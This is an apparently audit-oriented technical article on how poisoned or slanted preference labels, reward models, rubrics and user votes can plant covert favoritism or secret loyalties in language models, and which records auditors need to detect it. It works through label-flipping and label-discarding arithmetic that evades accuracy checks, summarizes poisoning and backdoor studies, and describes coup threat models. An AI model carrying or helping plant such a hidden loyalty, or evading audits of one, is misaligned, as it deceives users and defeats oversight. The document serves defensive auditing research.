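# Auditing human preference labels and reward models for covert favoritism toward one principal

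## The reward signal in training, and what favoritism toward one principal means

Developers train a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding some answers over others. The rewards come from people who compare answers, models that imitate those comparisons, other language models that grade against written criteria, and programs that check whether a task succeeded. Whoever controls these sources can influence how the finished model treats everyone it talks about, including its own developer. Auditors looking for covert favoritism want to know whether the rewards pushed the model to favor one person, company or state, and whether anyone disclosed it.

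### From text predictor to assistant

A model fresh from pretraining tends to continue a question instead of answering it. For example, it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training). Developers first address this by training the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are good answers to a wide range of prompts, written by people or, increasingly, by other language models.

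Preference pairs give the model a bad answer to compare with the good one, which demonstrations do not. The developer samples two answers to one prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to many such pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score for any prompt and answer. In the last step, the language model in training, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI established the method with InstructGPT in 2022, using 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, by Lambert's account.

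The last step has a brake on it. The algorithm maximizes

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and the developer picks β to set the price of drift. The brake limits how far the policy travels. It does nothing to make the scores fair, and reinforcement learning can enlarge even a slight tilt in them.

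### What one label does

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 73%, meaning that the reward model predicts 73 out of 100 annotators would pick A. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 mean the same as 2 and 1. An auditor therefore can't interpret a score of 4.7 for a flattering answer about a company without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

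The developer fits the reward model by minimizing a loss. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the earlier example, where A scored 2 and B scored 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the gap the other way more strongly.

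Searching the text of a data set is not enough to find a slant, because the slant can sit entirely in the label. Suppose a clinic asks which cloud provider to use, and Halden is an invented provider. Two records might read:

1. X: "Compare Halden with two rivals before you sign." Y: "Halden is the safe choice, look no further." Better: X.
2. X: "Compare Halden with two rivals before you sign." Y: "Halden is the safe choice, look no further." Better: Y.

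The two records contain the same answers, word for word, so a search for "Halden", or for praise of Halden, finds both. But the first record trains the reward model to score the advice to shop around above the sales pitch, and the second trains it to do the reverse. If the two answers start with equal scores, the labels push the gap between those scores equally hard in opposite directions.

This also limits how far one encouraging result generalizes. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to side covertly with one politician, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate random training transcripts for how concerning they looked. The monitor picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely as that share shrank. But the planted transcripts showed an assistant urging users toward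 extreme, harmful acts that would benefit the politician, so the harm was visible in the text. When both answers in a comparison are bland, a monitor that doesn't check which one won has nothing concerning to find.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, keeps the pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula but computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the policy now gives the answer to the probability that the starting model gave it. Training then raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, as in reward model training. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes DPO as supervised learning that bypasses both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. According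 to Lambert, DPO became popular among open models in late 2023. A developer who used only DPO has no reward model to hand over, so an auditor has to work from the pairs and the finished policy. A reversed label in the pairs distorts the policy directly, rather than through a reward model.

### Rewards without an annotator

Human labels now supply only part of the signal. For math and code, a program can often check the answer directly, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 reasoning model. R1's training still ended with a round that used both verifiable rewards and reward models for general preferences to train the same policy.

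*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) points out that a correctness check rarely settles whether an essay or medical advice is good. For such tasks, developers use AI graders, which are language models that score or compare answers in place of a person, and often give them a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of written criteria for a given prompt, each covering a dimension such as correctness or safety. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a simple scheme in which the grader marks each criterion pass or fail, and the reward is the share of passes. An answer that meets four of five criteria gets a reward of 0.8. If someone had covertly added one of those five criteria, it would determine a fifth of the reward, regardless of its content.

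The survey counts readability and auditability as advantages of rubrics, which seems right as far as it goes, since a criterion that names a company is easy to spot. The grader is much harder to inspect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI graders in rubric-based training on medical and scientific questions and found that the choice of grader alone substantially shifted the quality of the resulting policy. The experiment measured quality, not favoritism, but if swapping the grader changes the trained model, an unbiased rubric doesn't show that the grader applying it was unbiased. Rubrics can also change during training. *Rubrics on Trial* mentions a system called DR Tulu that revises its rubrics alongside the policy, so the final version on file may not be the one that scored the early answers.

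Models that use tools over many steps train in RL environments, which are task settings that bundle prompts, tools and a scoring program. Reward code combines the scores, weights and penalties into the single number that the algorithm maximizes. Several such rewards can shape one finished model. By 2026 a number of developers trained separate specialist models and then trained one final model to absorb their skills; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A bias in any one specialist's rewards could in principle pass into the final model, and an auditor who sees only the last stage of training would miss where it came from.

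### Principal, covert favoritism, secret loyalty

A *principal* is the person, company, state or other actor whose interests a model might favor because of its training. *Covert favoritism* is a trained tendency to favor one principal without disclosure to users, operators or auditors. A *secret loyalty* is the strong form, in which someone deliberately made the model advance the principal's interests and kept quiet about it. Favoritism can also arise unintentionally. In 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI called the behavior unintended.

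In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for technical researchers, Kwon and colleagues (2026) name hostile states and executives at AI companies among the likely principals. They place secret loyalties on two dimensions, which the research organization Forethought summarizes in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth ranges from a model that responds only to a single trigger the attacker chose, such as a password, to one that looks in every conversation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth ranges from one act fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular security hole, to whatever the model judges will serve the principal best.

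A loyalty that is narrow on both counts is hardly different from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off a hidden behavior. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts a backdoor, whose maker decides in advance what the model will do and when, with a loyalty, whose maker specifies only a goal and leaves the model to work out how to advance it. Slanted preference labels would probably produce something in between, a model that favors a certain company in its tone and recommendations whenever that company comes up.

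Plenty of behavior looks like covert favoritism but isn't. For example, a shopping assistant that recommends only its owner's products may be following a published rule. Kwon and colleagues call such loyalties overt, and think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with them. The same behavior is covert favoritism if the owner conceals the rule, so an auditor has to read the published policies before calling anything covert.

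Political slant has no particular beneficiary. A model with a slant might speak well of tax cuts whoever proposes them, while a model with a principal would do so only when one politician proposes them. The boundary can be unclear, and Lamerton and Roger measured how often training for loyalty to one politician extended to others. Part of their training data showed the assistant refusing to take the side of other, similar politicians. With those refusals included, their mid-sized model never showed loyalty to the wrong politician in 100 test conversations. When they trained only on examples of the loyalty itself, the model did so in 19 of 100, mostly for politicians from the same political cluster, which made its behavior closer to a political slant.

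Favoritism toward one principal differs from flattery because the favored party stays the same when the user changes. A flattering model praises one founder's startup and then, in a conversation with a competitor, praises the competitor's. An auditor can therefore vary the user and check whether the model keeps favoring the same party.

Having a definite beneficiary also helps auditors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that a backdoor trigger could be almost anything, whereas the states, companies and powerful individuals who might plausibly want a loyal model form a long but finite list. However, checking each candidate takes many varied scenarios. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, five fixed questioning techniques caught nothing when the auditor lacked the principal's name, even when the auditor knew the condition that switched the loyalty on. With the name,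 the best result for any technique on any model was 17%.

### Why people worry, and a reason to doubt

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on other people, because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems replace those people, this check disappears, and a small group that holds the systems' loyalty could seize power, even in an established democracy. Keeping the loyalty secret would let this happen without overseers noticing. In their account, the head of an AI company could direct an automated workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation would do the same to its successors, and the loyalty would eventually reach military systems. They state that their argument holds only if AI surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, and if governments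 and armies deploy that AI.

It is much less clear whether anyone can reliably train such a loyalty today. A loyal model must represent the principal, work out what the principal wants, recognize opportunities in situations its training never covered, and weigh the risk of exposure. A simple backdoor needs none of this, and about 250 malicious documents have been enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a loyalty would take substantially more data, and Lamerton and Roger's results are consistent with that. Their fixed-trigger backdoor reached roughly 100% activation with under 1,000 samples. Their loyalty, trained on 60,237 conversations, activated in about 70% of the test conversations where it should have, and it was narrow, tied to a single politician and a single kind of user. They planted it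 by training on written conversations, which leaves open whether reward signals could do the same.

An auditor might fairly reply that this doubt deserves limited weight. In January 2026, Forethought guessed in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that audits based only on a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time. By May, Lamerton and Roger had small models that such audits missed. Sentiment is also far easier to plant in a model than strategy. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which fine-tuning on data stripped of every overt reference to the United Kingdom still left GPT-4.1 with a pro-UK sentiment. Sentiment can be enough for covert favoritism, because a model can rank one supplier first slightly too often without having a plan or understanding the supplier's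 interests. Lambert describes RLHF as a general method for building such subtle behavioral features into a model.

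## How a small bias in the feedback grows during training

A slight bias in the labels can grow during training until it shows up in most of the model's answers. A short calculation of this growth helps an auditor judge how small a bias is worth looking for.

### One hundred reversed labels

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs in which the two answers differ only in that one favors a principal, P. Honest annotators with no view on P would pick each kind of answer about half the time, so the example starts with labels split 500 to 500. If someone then reverses 100 of the labels that went against P, the split becomes 600 to 400.

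The reward model fits these labels best when it gives the favorable answer a 60% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that probability corresponds to a score gap of ln(600/400) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With the honest labels, the gap would have been zero.

Maximizing the average score minus the drift penalty, β × KL, has an exact solution. For any prompt, the best policy gives each answer the probability

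new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probability of an answer that favors P by the probability of one that doesn't cancels Z and leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(gap / β)

At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of favoring P by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power). If the starting model favors P in 5% of its answers, training raises its odds from 5 to 95 to about 3 to 1, so the trained model favors P in about 75% of its answers.

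The result depends heavily on how many labels someone reversed and on the price of drift:

| Labels reversed, out of 1,000 | Split | Score gap | A 5% habit becomes, at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 520 to 480 | 0.08 | 10% | 6% |
| 50 | 550 to 450 | 0.20 | 28% | 7% |
| 100 | 600 to 400 | 0.41 | 75% | 11% |
| 200 | 700 to 300 | 0.85 | 99.6% | 22% |

DPO has the same optimum. Its scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so a fitted gap of 0.41 at β = 0.1 means the odds have already grown 58-fold. A gap of a given size multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever produced it, including a slanted rubric criterion or a hidden term in the reward code.

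If the 1,000 pairs are part of a data set of 100,000, the reversed labels make up 0.1% of it. Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators chose. The tampering would barely change that accuracy. When annotators split evenly on honestly labeled pairs about P, a reward model that always scores the favorable answer higher is right half the time, and no reward model could do better. If the held-out pairs were tampered with in the same way, the model is right on 60% of the pairs about P. Those make up 1% of all held-out pairs, so overall accuracy rises by a tenth of a percentage point.

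The 75% figure depends on assumptions, most of which make it too high. It assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly and applies it to every answer that favors P, including answers unlike those in the 1,000 pairs. It also assumes that favorable and neutral answers are equally good in other respects. If the favorable ones are usually worse, the rest of the reward offsets some of the bias. Finally, it assumes that the developer trains to the optimum, but real training runs often stop well short of it. The figure also depends on the choice of β = 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so an auditor needs to know the scale of the scores to interpret a recorded β.

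In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result for a different bias, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) They show that, among answers to one prompt, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a score gap between the two groups. For favoritism, the equivalent comparisons pair an answer that favors P with one that doesn't, so an auditor has to find and count those pairs. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model favors P. If it does so once in 1,000 answers instead of once in 20, the same 58-fold multiplication raises the rate to only about 5%.

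Researchers also tested the prediction on public reward models. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as predicted. The prediction therefore held for a bias that nobody had planted on purpose, but these results are averages over many prompts, and the proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimization.

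### Picking the winner from 32 answers

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, often to train the policy on it. If 5% of the policy's answers favor P, a set of 32 answers has about an 81% chance of including at least one that favors P (1 − 0.95³²).

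If the reward model scores every favorable answer above every neutral one, the winner favors P in 81% of cases after one round, and training on the winners and repeating the process would bring the rate close to 100%. The 81% is an upper limit for the first round, because the gap is only 0.41 and the scores of ordinary answers vary by a point or more, so a good neutral answer would often beat a mediocre favorable one.

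Shapira and colleagues show that if a share U of the policy's answers score no higher than a given answer, best-of-N multiplies that answer's frequency by exactly N × U^(N−1). With N = 32, an answer with a median score is almost never selected. An answer at the 90th percentile is selected about 1.2 times as often as the policy writes it, and one at the 99th percentile about 23 times as often. The growth of a bias therefore depends on how often favorable answers score in the top few percent.

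### Favorable mentions from a few percent of the data

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in training data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data to try to make a model mention a chosen entity favorably or, in separate runs, unfavorably. They did this for Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. The experiment is an unusually close match for covert favoritism because the favorable runs had named beneficiaries.

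The researchers used two public data sets. Stanford Human Preferences is based on Reddit users' votes and has about 349,000 training pairs. The part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data that they used has about 44,000. They added new pairs whose labels rewarded mentions of a chosen entity in a chosen tone, 3,500 pairs (1%) for the Reddit data and 2,000 (4.6%) for HH-RLHF. Another language model wrote the planted replies by lightly revising replies that people had preferred, so they closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning.

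Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the poisoning. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the clean reward model agreed with the labels 71.8% of the time, and the poisoned models averaged the same. On the Reddit data, the figures were 72.6% for the clean model and 72.7% for the poisoned ones. The difference appeared only when the researchers compared a planted reply with the reply that people had originally preferred. The reward models poisoned through HH-RLHF scored the planted reply higher in 87.8% of these comparisons, while the clean model did so in 22.2%.

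The team then ran three rounds of best-of-32 on the policy. They counted a combination of data set, entity and tone as successful if mentions in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of the 24 combinations succeeded. When the target tone was positive, all six entities on HH-RLHF and four of six on the Reddit data ended up in at least 95% of the model's answers. No negative target came close to that, and five combinations ended at 3% or below. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored the negative replies above the original reply 14% of the time, compared with 31% for the positive ones. That may partly explain the gap, but it doesn't hold on the Reddit data, where the clean reward model scored negative replies slightly higher than positive ones. Praise for a principal seems easier to plant than criticism of its rivals.

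In these cases, with one exception, the poisoning took hold in the policy only if the reward model scored planted replies above the originally preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was unfavorable mentions of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, which reached 11.2% of answers although the reward model favored the planted replies only 71.4% of the time. The poisoning also took hold in every case where the policy already produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its samples before any best-of-N training. That is close to the 5% habit in the example above, and at that rate a batch of 32 answers usually contains at least one such mention. An auditor shouldn't treat 82.8% or 5.3% as a safe level, since both come from 24 runs on one pair of models.

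The 5.3% matters because the poison entered training by two routes. Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put planted replies into the demonstrations, where they made up 5.1% of the Reddit data and 2.3% of HH-RLHF. The demonstrations made the policy occasionally write the planted mentions, and the poisoned reward model then selected them. To test the effect of poisoned demonstrations alone, the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. It picked few answers with planted mentions early on, and many only once most of the answers contained them. The researchers conclude that developers can protect themselves by taking reward-model data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the demonstrations. They didn't retrain the policy on the clean reward model's choices, so it's not fully established that this defense works.

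The experiment is also dated. The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model had 3 billion. Some of the successful policies mentioned the entity in almost every answer, even when it was irrelevant, which any user would notice. A more careful attacker would want the favoritism to appear only in some conversations.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tied a bias to a short trigger phrase and compared 22 models. They rewrote 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs so that the winning answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the question ended with the phrase. They then trained each model with DPO and measured how much more often it mentioned the target than a clean copy did. Without the phrase, most of the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

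With the phrase, mentions of the target rose by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen1.5 14B, averaged over the four targets. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Yi family the larger model was more resistant, but in the Qwen2.5 family the 14-billion-parameter model was far more susceptible than the 3-billion one. The effect also varied by target within a single model, as Llama 2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often after the same treatment but Tesla only 4 points more often. A developer who tests a pipeline with one planted entity and sees no effect could therefore be badly wrong in assuming that it is safe for other entities.

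Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5%. The logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with that share. In their fit for Tesla in Llama 3 8B, each additional percentage point of poisoned pairs roughly quadruples the mention rate. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a rate can't exceed 100%, but it is consistent with odds that multiply.

### Reversed labels, and honest labels that carry a slant

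Both experiments changed the text of answers, so in principle someone could find the planted text. An annotator who wanted to help a principal would more likely leave the text alone and mark the wrong answer as the winner. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of label reversal on a public safety data set, with LLaMA 7B as the policy and the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. The attack aimed to make the model write longer answers, which cost users more when a provider charges by length, and had nothing to do with loyalty.

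In one experiment, 5% of the labels were reversed in each of two runs. In the first run, the reversed pairs were picked at random from those where the shorter answer had won. In the second, they were the pairs where a reversal would most strengthen the preference for longer answers and do the least damage to safety.

| | Clean labels | 5% reversed at random | 5% reversed selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
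| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The selective reversals advanced the attacker's goal more than the random ones and harmed safety less, so a developer who checked only for harmful answers would have found the more effective attack harder to notice. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. The experiment is a loose guide to favoritism because every answer has a length, so a model can learn to prefer long answers from thousands of pairs, but it can learn much about favoring a principal only from the pairs that mention that principal.

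PoisonBench also tests reversed labels. In 5% of a different data set, Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers on a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, again tied to a trigger phrase. Helpfulness fell substantially in all 22 models. Honesty fell much less, and in some models barely at all. Reversed labels seem to work more consistently across models than planted mentions do, though only for some qualities.

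*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of the fewest labels an attacker must reverse to steer a reward model to a chosen target. It shows that an attacker can often replace one set of reversals with a smaller set that yields the same reward function, so counting suspicious labels can understate an attack's effect. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that an attacker who can only reverse labels is limited to the existing pairs, and that each reversal affects the policy indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict.

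*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who injects new pairs may need a large number of them. In *Best-of-Venom*, 1% was enough, probably because Baumgärtner and colleagues targeted one habit that the policy already showed occasionally, while the proof concerns what an attacker may need in general.

Preference labels can also carry a bias when every label is accurate. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained Qwen2.5 7B so that, on some prompts, its better answers tended to contain an irrelevant bias and its worse answers didn't. The bias was at first just the word "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for annotators, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. A survey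 of human judges gave a similar imbalance, 36% to 1%.

GPT-4.1 compared two versions of nearly the same answer and preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a preference pair records only which answer won, and the reward model fitted to these pairs preferred the version *with* the word in 77% of such comparisons. Its average scores for the two versions differed by 0.61, the same order of magnitude as the 0.41 in the worked example. Under both PPO and DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to essentially 100%. The researchers repeated the experiment with best-of-N and other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and every bias increased in the policy's selected answers.

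A bias toward one principal can come from correct labels if the answers that favor that principal happened to be the better ones. Fresh annotators would agree with these labels, so relabeling the data would not help an auditor find the bias. The pattern could arise innocently if a company's own documentation had taught the model to write its best answers about that company's products. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes another possible innocent cause, in which annotators' working conditions systematically shift their choices and training then strengthens the shift.

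Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They also trained two models without that link, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, against reward models fitted to the biased pairs. The word rose from 10% to 21% of answers in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, much less than the jump from 5% to 75% above. They measured these increases at the point in training where answer quality peaked, which is closer to what a developer would release. When they mixed biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, the amplification emerged once those pairs made up 5% of the data.

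### Votes from users

When a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, its users are in effect annotators. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, notes that this lets outsiders shift a model gradually without breaking into any internal system.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only send prompts and vote on the model's responses. The attacker asked for a response that could come out one of two ways, then upvoted only the version they wanted to spread. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr 7B on them, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from single up or down votes instead of pairwise comparisons. In the standard setting, 10% of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

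On multiple-choice questions, the model picked a false statement about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before, and a false financial headline 81% of the time, compared with 34%. Its score on a standard test of general ability stayed about the same. In open-ended answers, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions, but with up to 5,000 examples it went back to its old answers about the animal and the headline. It gave the planted answers about them only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and then in 16% of cases.

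Hillel and colleagues describe the results under DPO as comparable, which seems generous. The effect under DPO was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also finds a gap between how models rank answers and what they write. Researchers used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to teach models to disparage AI whenever a certain topic came up. The models learned to assign the right probabilities to the two answers in a pair, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

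This is partly because training multiplies the odds of a behavior. Models already write insecure code occasionally, so training can make it more frequent. A made-up fact about an invented animal has almost no starting probability, so it stays rare even after a large multiplier. A recommendation for a well-known company is much more like the insecure code, so these weak results are less reassuring than they look.

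### Does the share of biased pairs matter, or the number?

The experiments appear to disagree about whether ordinary data dilutes the effect of poisoned data. Fu and colleagues found an effect that grew with the share of poisoned pairs, and Hahm and colleagues found that amplification emerged at 5%. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In their tests on the financial headline, 100 poisoned examples had a detectable effect, and the model still picked the false headline 73% of the time when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones 100 to 1.

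The disagreement over whether the share or the number of poisoned labels matters may be smaller than it seems. When researchers vary the share in a data set of fixed size, the number changes too, so the test can't separate their effects. Hillel and colleagues varied them separately, and suggest that ordinary feedback fails to cancel the poison because most of it concerns other things. The worked example supports this explanation. Its score gap comes from 600 labels against 400, and adding 99,000 pairs about cooking or tax forms doesn't change it, but adding honest pairs that compare favorable and neutral answers about P does. An auditor therefore learns little from the size of a data set and much more from the number of honest labels about the principal in question.

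### Mentions are not yet a loyalty

None of these experiments produced a secret loyalty in the strong sense. The models learned to name a company, to praise or criticize it, to write more, or to repeat a false claim. Nobody tested whether a model trained this way would look for chances to help a principal in situations outside its training, or hide that it was doing so. The bias in the poisoned *Best-of-Venom* policies activated almost everywhere but produced only one behavior. The models were also modest in size. Fu and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Baumgärtner, Wang, Hillel, Hahm and their respective colleagues trained policies of 11 billion or fewer.

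Biased labels alone might have trouble producing the strong form. Suppose that annotators favor some scheming act on P's behalf by 80 to 20, and that the starting model would commit it once in a million answers. At β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the odds by about a million, which would put the act in about half of all answers. But the reward model can only score answers that the policy writes, and one pass over InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would probably never produce the act, so training would have no examples of it to reinforce.

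That obstacle shrinks if something else makes the behavior more common. In *Best-of-Venom*, planted demonstrations increased favorable mentions, and the biased reward model then reinforced them. Lamerton and Roger also planted a loyalty through written conversations, so an audit that checks the preference labels but not the demonstrations would miss that route.

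## Which records to ask for, and how to check that they are the ones used

Because a reward model's accuracy barely changes when someone tampers with the labels, an auditor needs the underlying records and a way to check that the developer trained on them. Few developers will hand over everything, so each request needs a fallback.

### The request list

| Record | What it can reveal | Best substitute if the developer refuses |
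|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs with their labels, including users' votes | Whether answers that favor one principal win more often than their quality explains | A random sample that the auditor picks, plus counts of how often favorable answers met neutral ones and which side won |
| Annotator identifiers and timestamps | Whether a few people or a few days account for the bias | One fixed code per annotator in place of a name, and dates without times |
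| Discarded labels, with the reason for each | Whether filtering removed labels that went against a principal | Counts by reason and by winning side, plus a sample |
| Every version of the annotator instructions | Whether a sentence told annotators to favor someone, and when | The labeling contractor's own copies, or interviews with annotators |
| Demonstrations | Whether the policy picked up the habit before reward training began | Searches that the auditor specifies and watches on site |
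| Reward-model weights and checkpoints | Whether the same text scores differently depending on the principal it names | Scoring access to every checkpoint |
| Grader prompts and rubrics, with edit history | Whether a criterion rewarded a principal, and who added it | Reading them on site, plus scoring access to the grader |
| Reward code and the weight of each term | Whether the total includes a bonus or penalty that no other record mentions | A run of the code on the auditor's own test episodes, with a separate figure for each term |
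| RL environments and the task mix | Whether helping one principal was the way to score well | A task list with counts, and a few environments to run on site |
| Logged training episodes with their scores | What the policy wrote and what reward it received | A random sample that the auditor picks |
| The list of who could change each record | Who had the opportunity, and whether one person controlled several records | Permission settings with job titles in place of names |

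Discarded labels are easy to overlook. In the earlier example, honest labels on 1,000 pairs about a principal P split 500 to 500. If someone throws out 167 of the labels that went against P, the split becomes 500 to 333, or about 60 to 40. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.41, the same as if someone had reversed 100 of them instead. The remaining labels are all honest, so an auditor who sees only the final data set may find nothing wrong.

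The edit history of the annotator instructions matters for a similar reason. If the instructions told annotators for two weeks to prefer answers that endorse Halden, the invented cloud provider, and someone then deleted that sentence, the final document would not show it. With every version and its timestamp, an auditor can group the labels by the instructions in force and check whether Halden's win rate rose during those two weeks.

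Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint (the copy of a model saved at the end of training) can miss problems that arose much earlier. The same applies to reward models. If a developer replaced the reward model three times during a run, the final version scored only the policy's answers from the last part of the run. An auditor should ask for every version and the range of training steps it was used for.

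The list also depends on how the developer trained the model. If the developer used only DPO, the reward-model rows don't apply. If it merged several specialist models, the auditor should request the whole list for each of them.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes working out an "exchange rate" between model access, data and computing power, so that an auditor who can't get one can ask for more of another. If the only question is whether the reward model prefers one principal's name, scoring access and enough compute to score a million texts are nearly as good as having the weights. But extra compute can't recover a deleted instruction or show who deleted it.

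### Four levels of access

With queries only, an auditor can send prompts to the finished model and read its answers, as any customer can. With scoring access, the auditor can also submit a prompt and an answer to the reward model and get back the score that training would have used. An auditor with the weights can inspect a model's internal activity, compute how small changes to a text change the score, and train copies further. At the highest level of access, the auditor examines the full records on the developer's premises.

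These levels can't be strictly ranked. An auditor who has the policy's weights but no records can study the favoritism closely and still not know where it came from, while one who has the labels and reward code but no weights may be able to trace a bias to its source without knowing whether it affected the finished model.

The usual terms are a little different, and researchers don't agree on them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for access through queries, "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, and "white-box" for access to the full weights. It calls access to code, documentation and training data "outside-the-box", which covers most of the request list above. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access and uses "grey-box" for someone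 who holds a deployed system's logs and prompts but not its weights. Because these terms vary, an audit report is clearer if it lists the records the auditor held.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone aren't enough. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss hidden triggers. Queries also test the whole system at once, so if a filter removes some of the answers, the auditor can't study the model separately from the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. When queries do reveal a problem, they give few clues to its cause.

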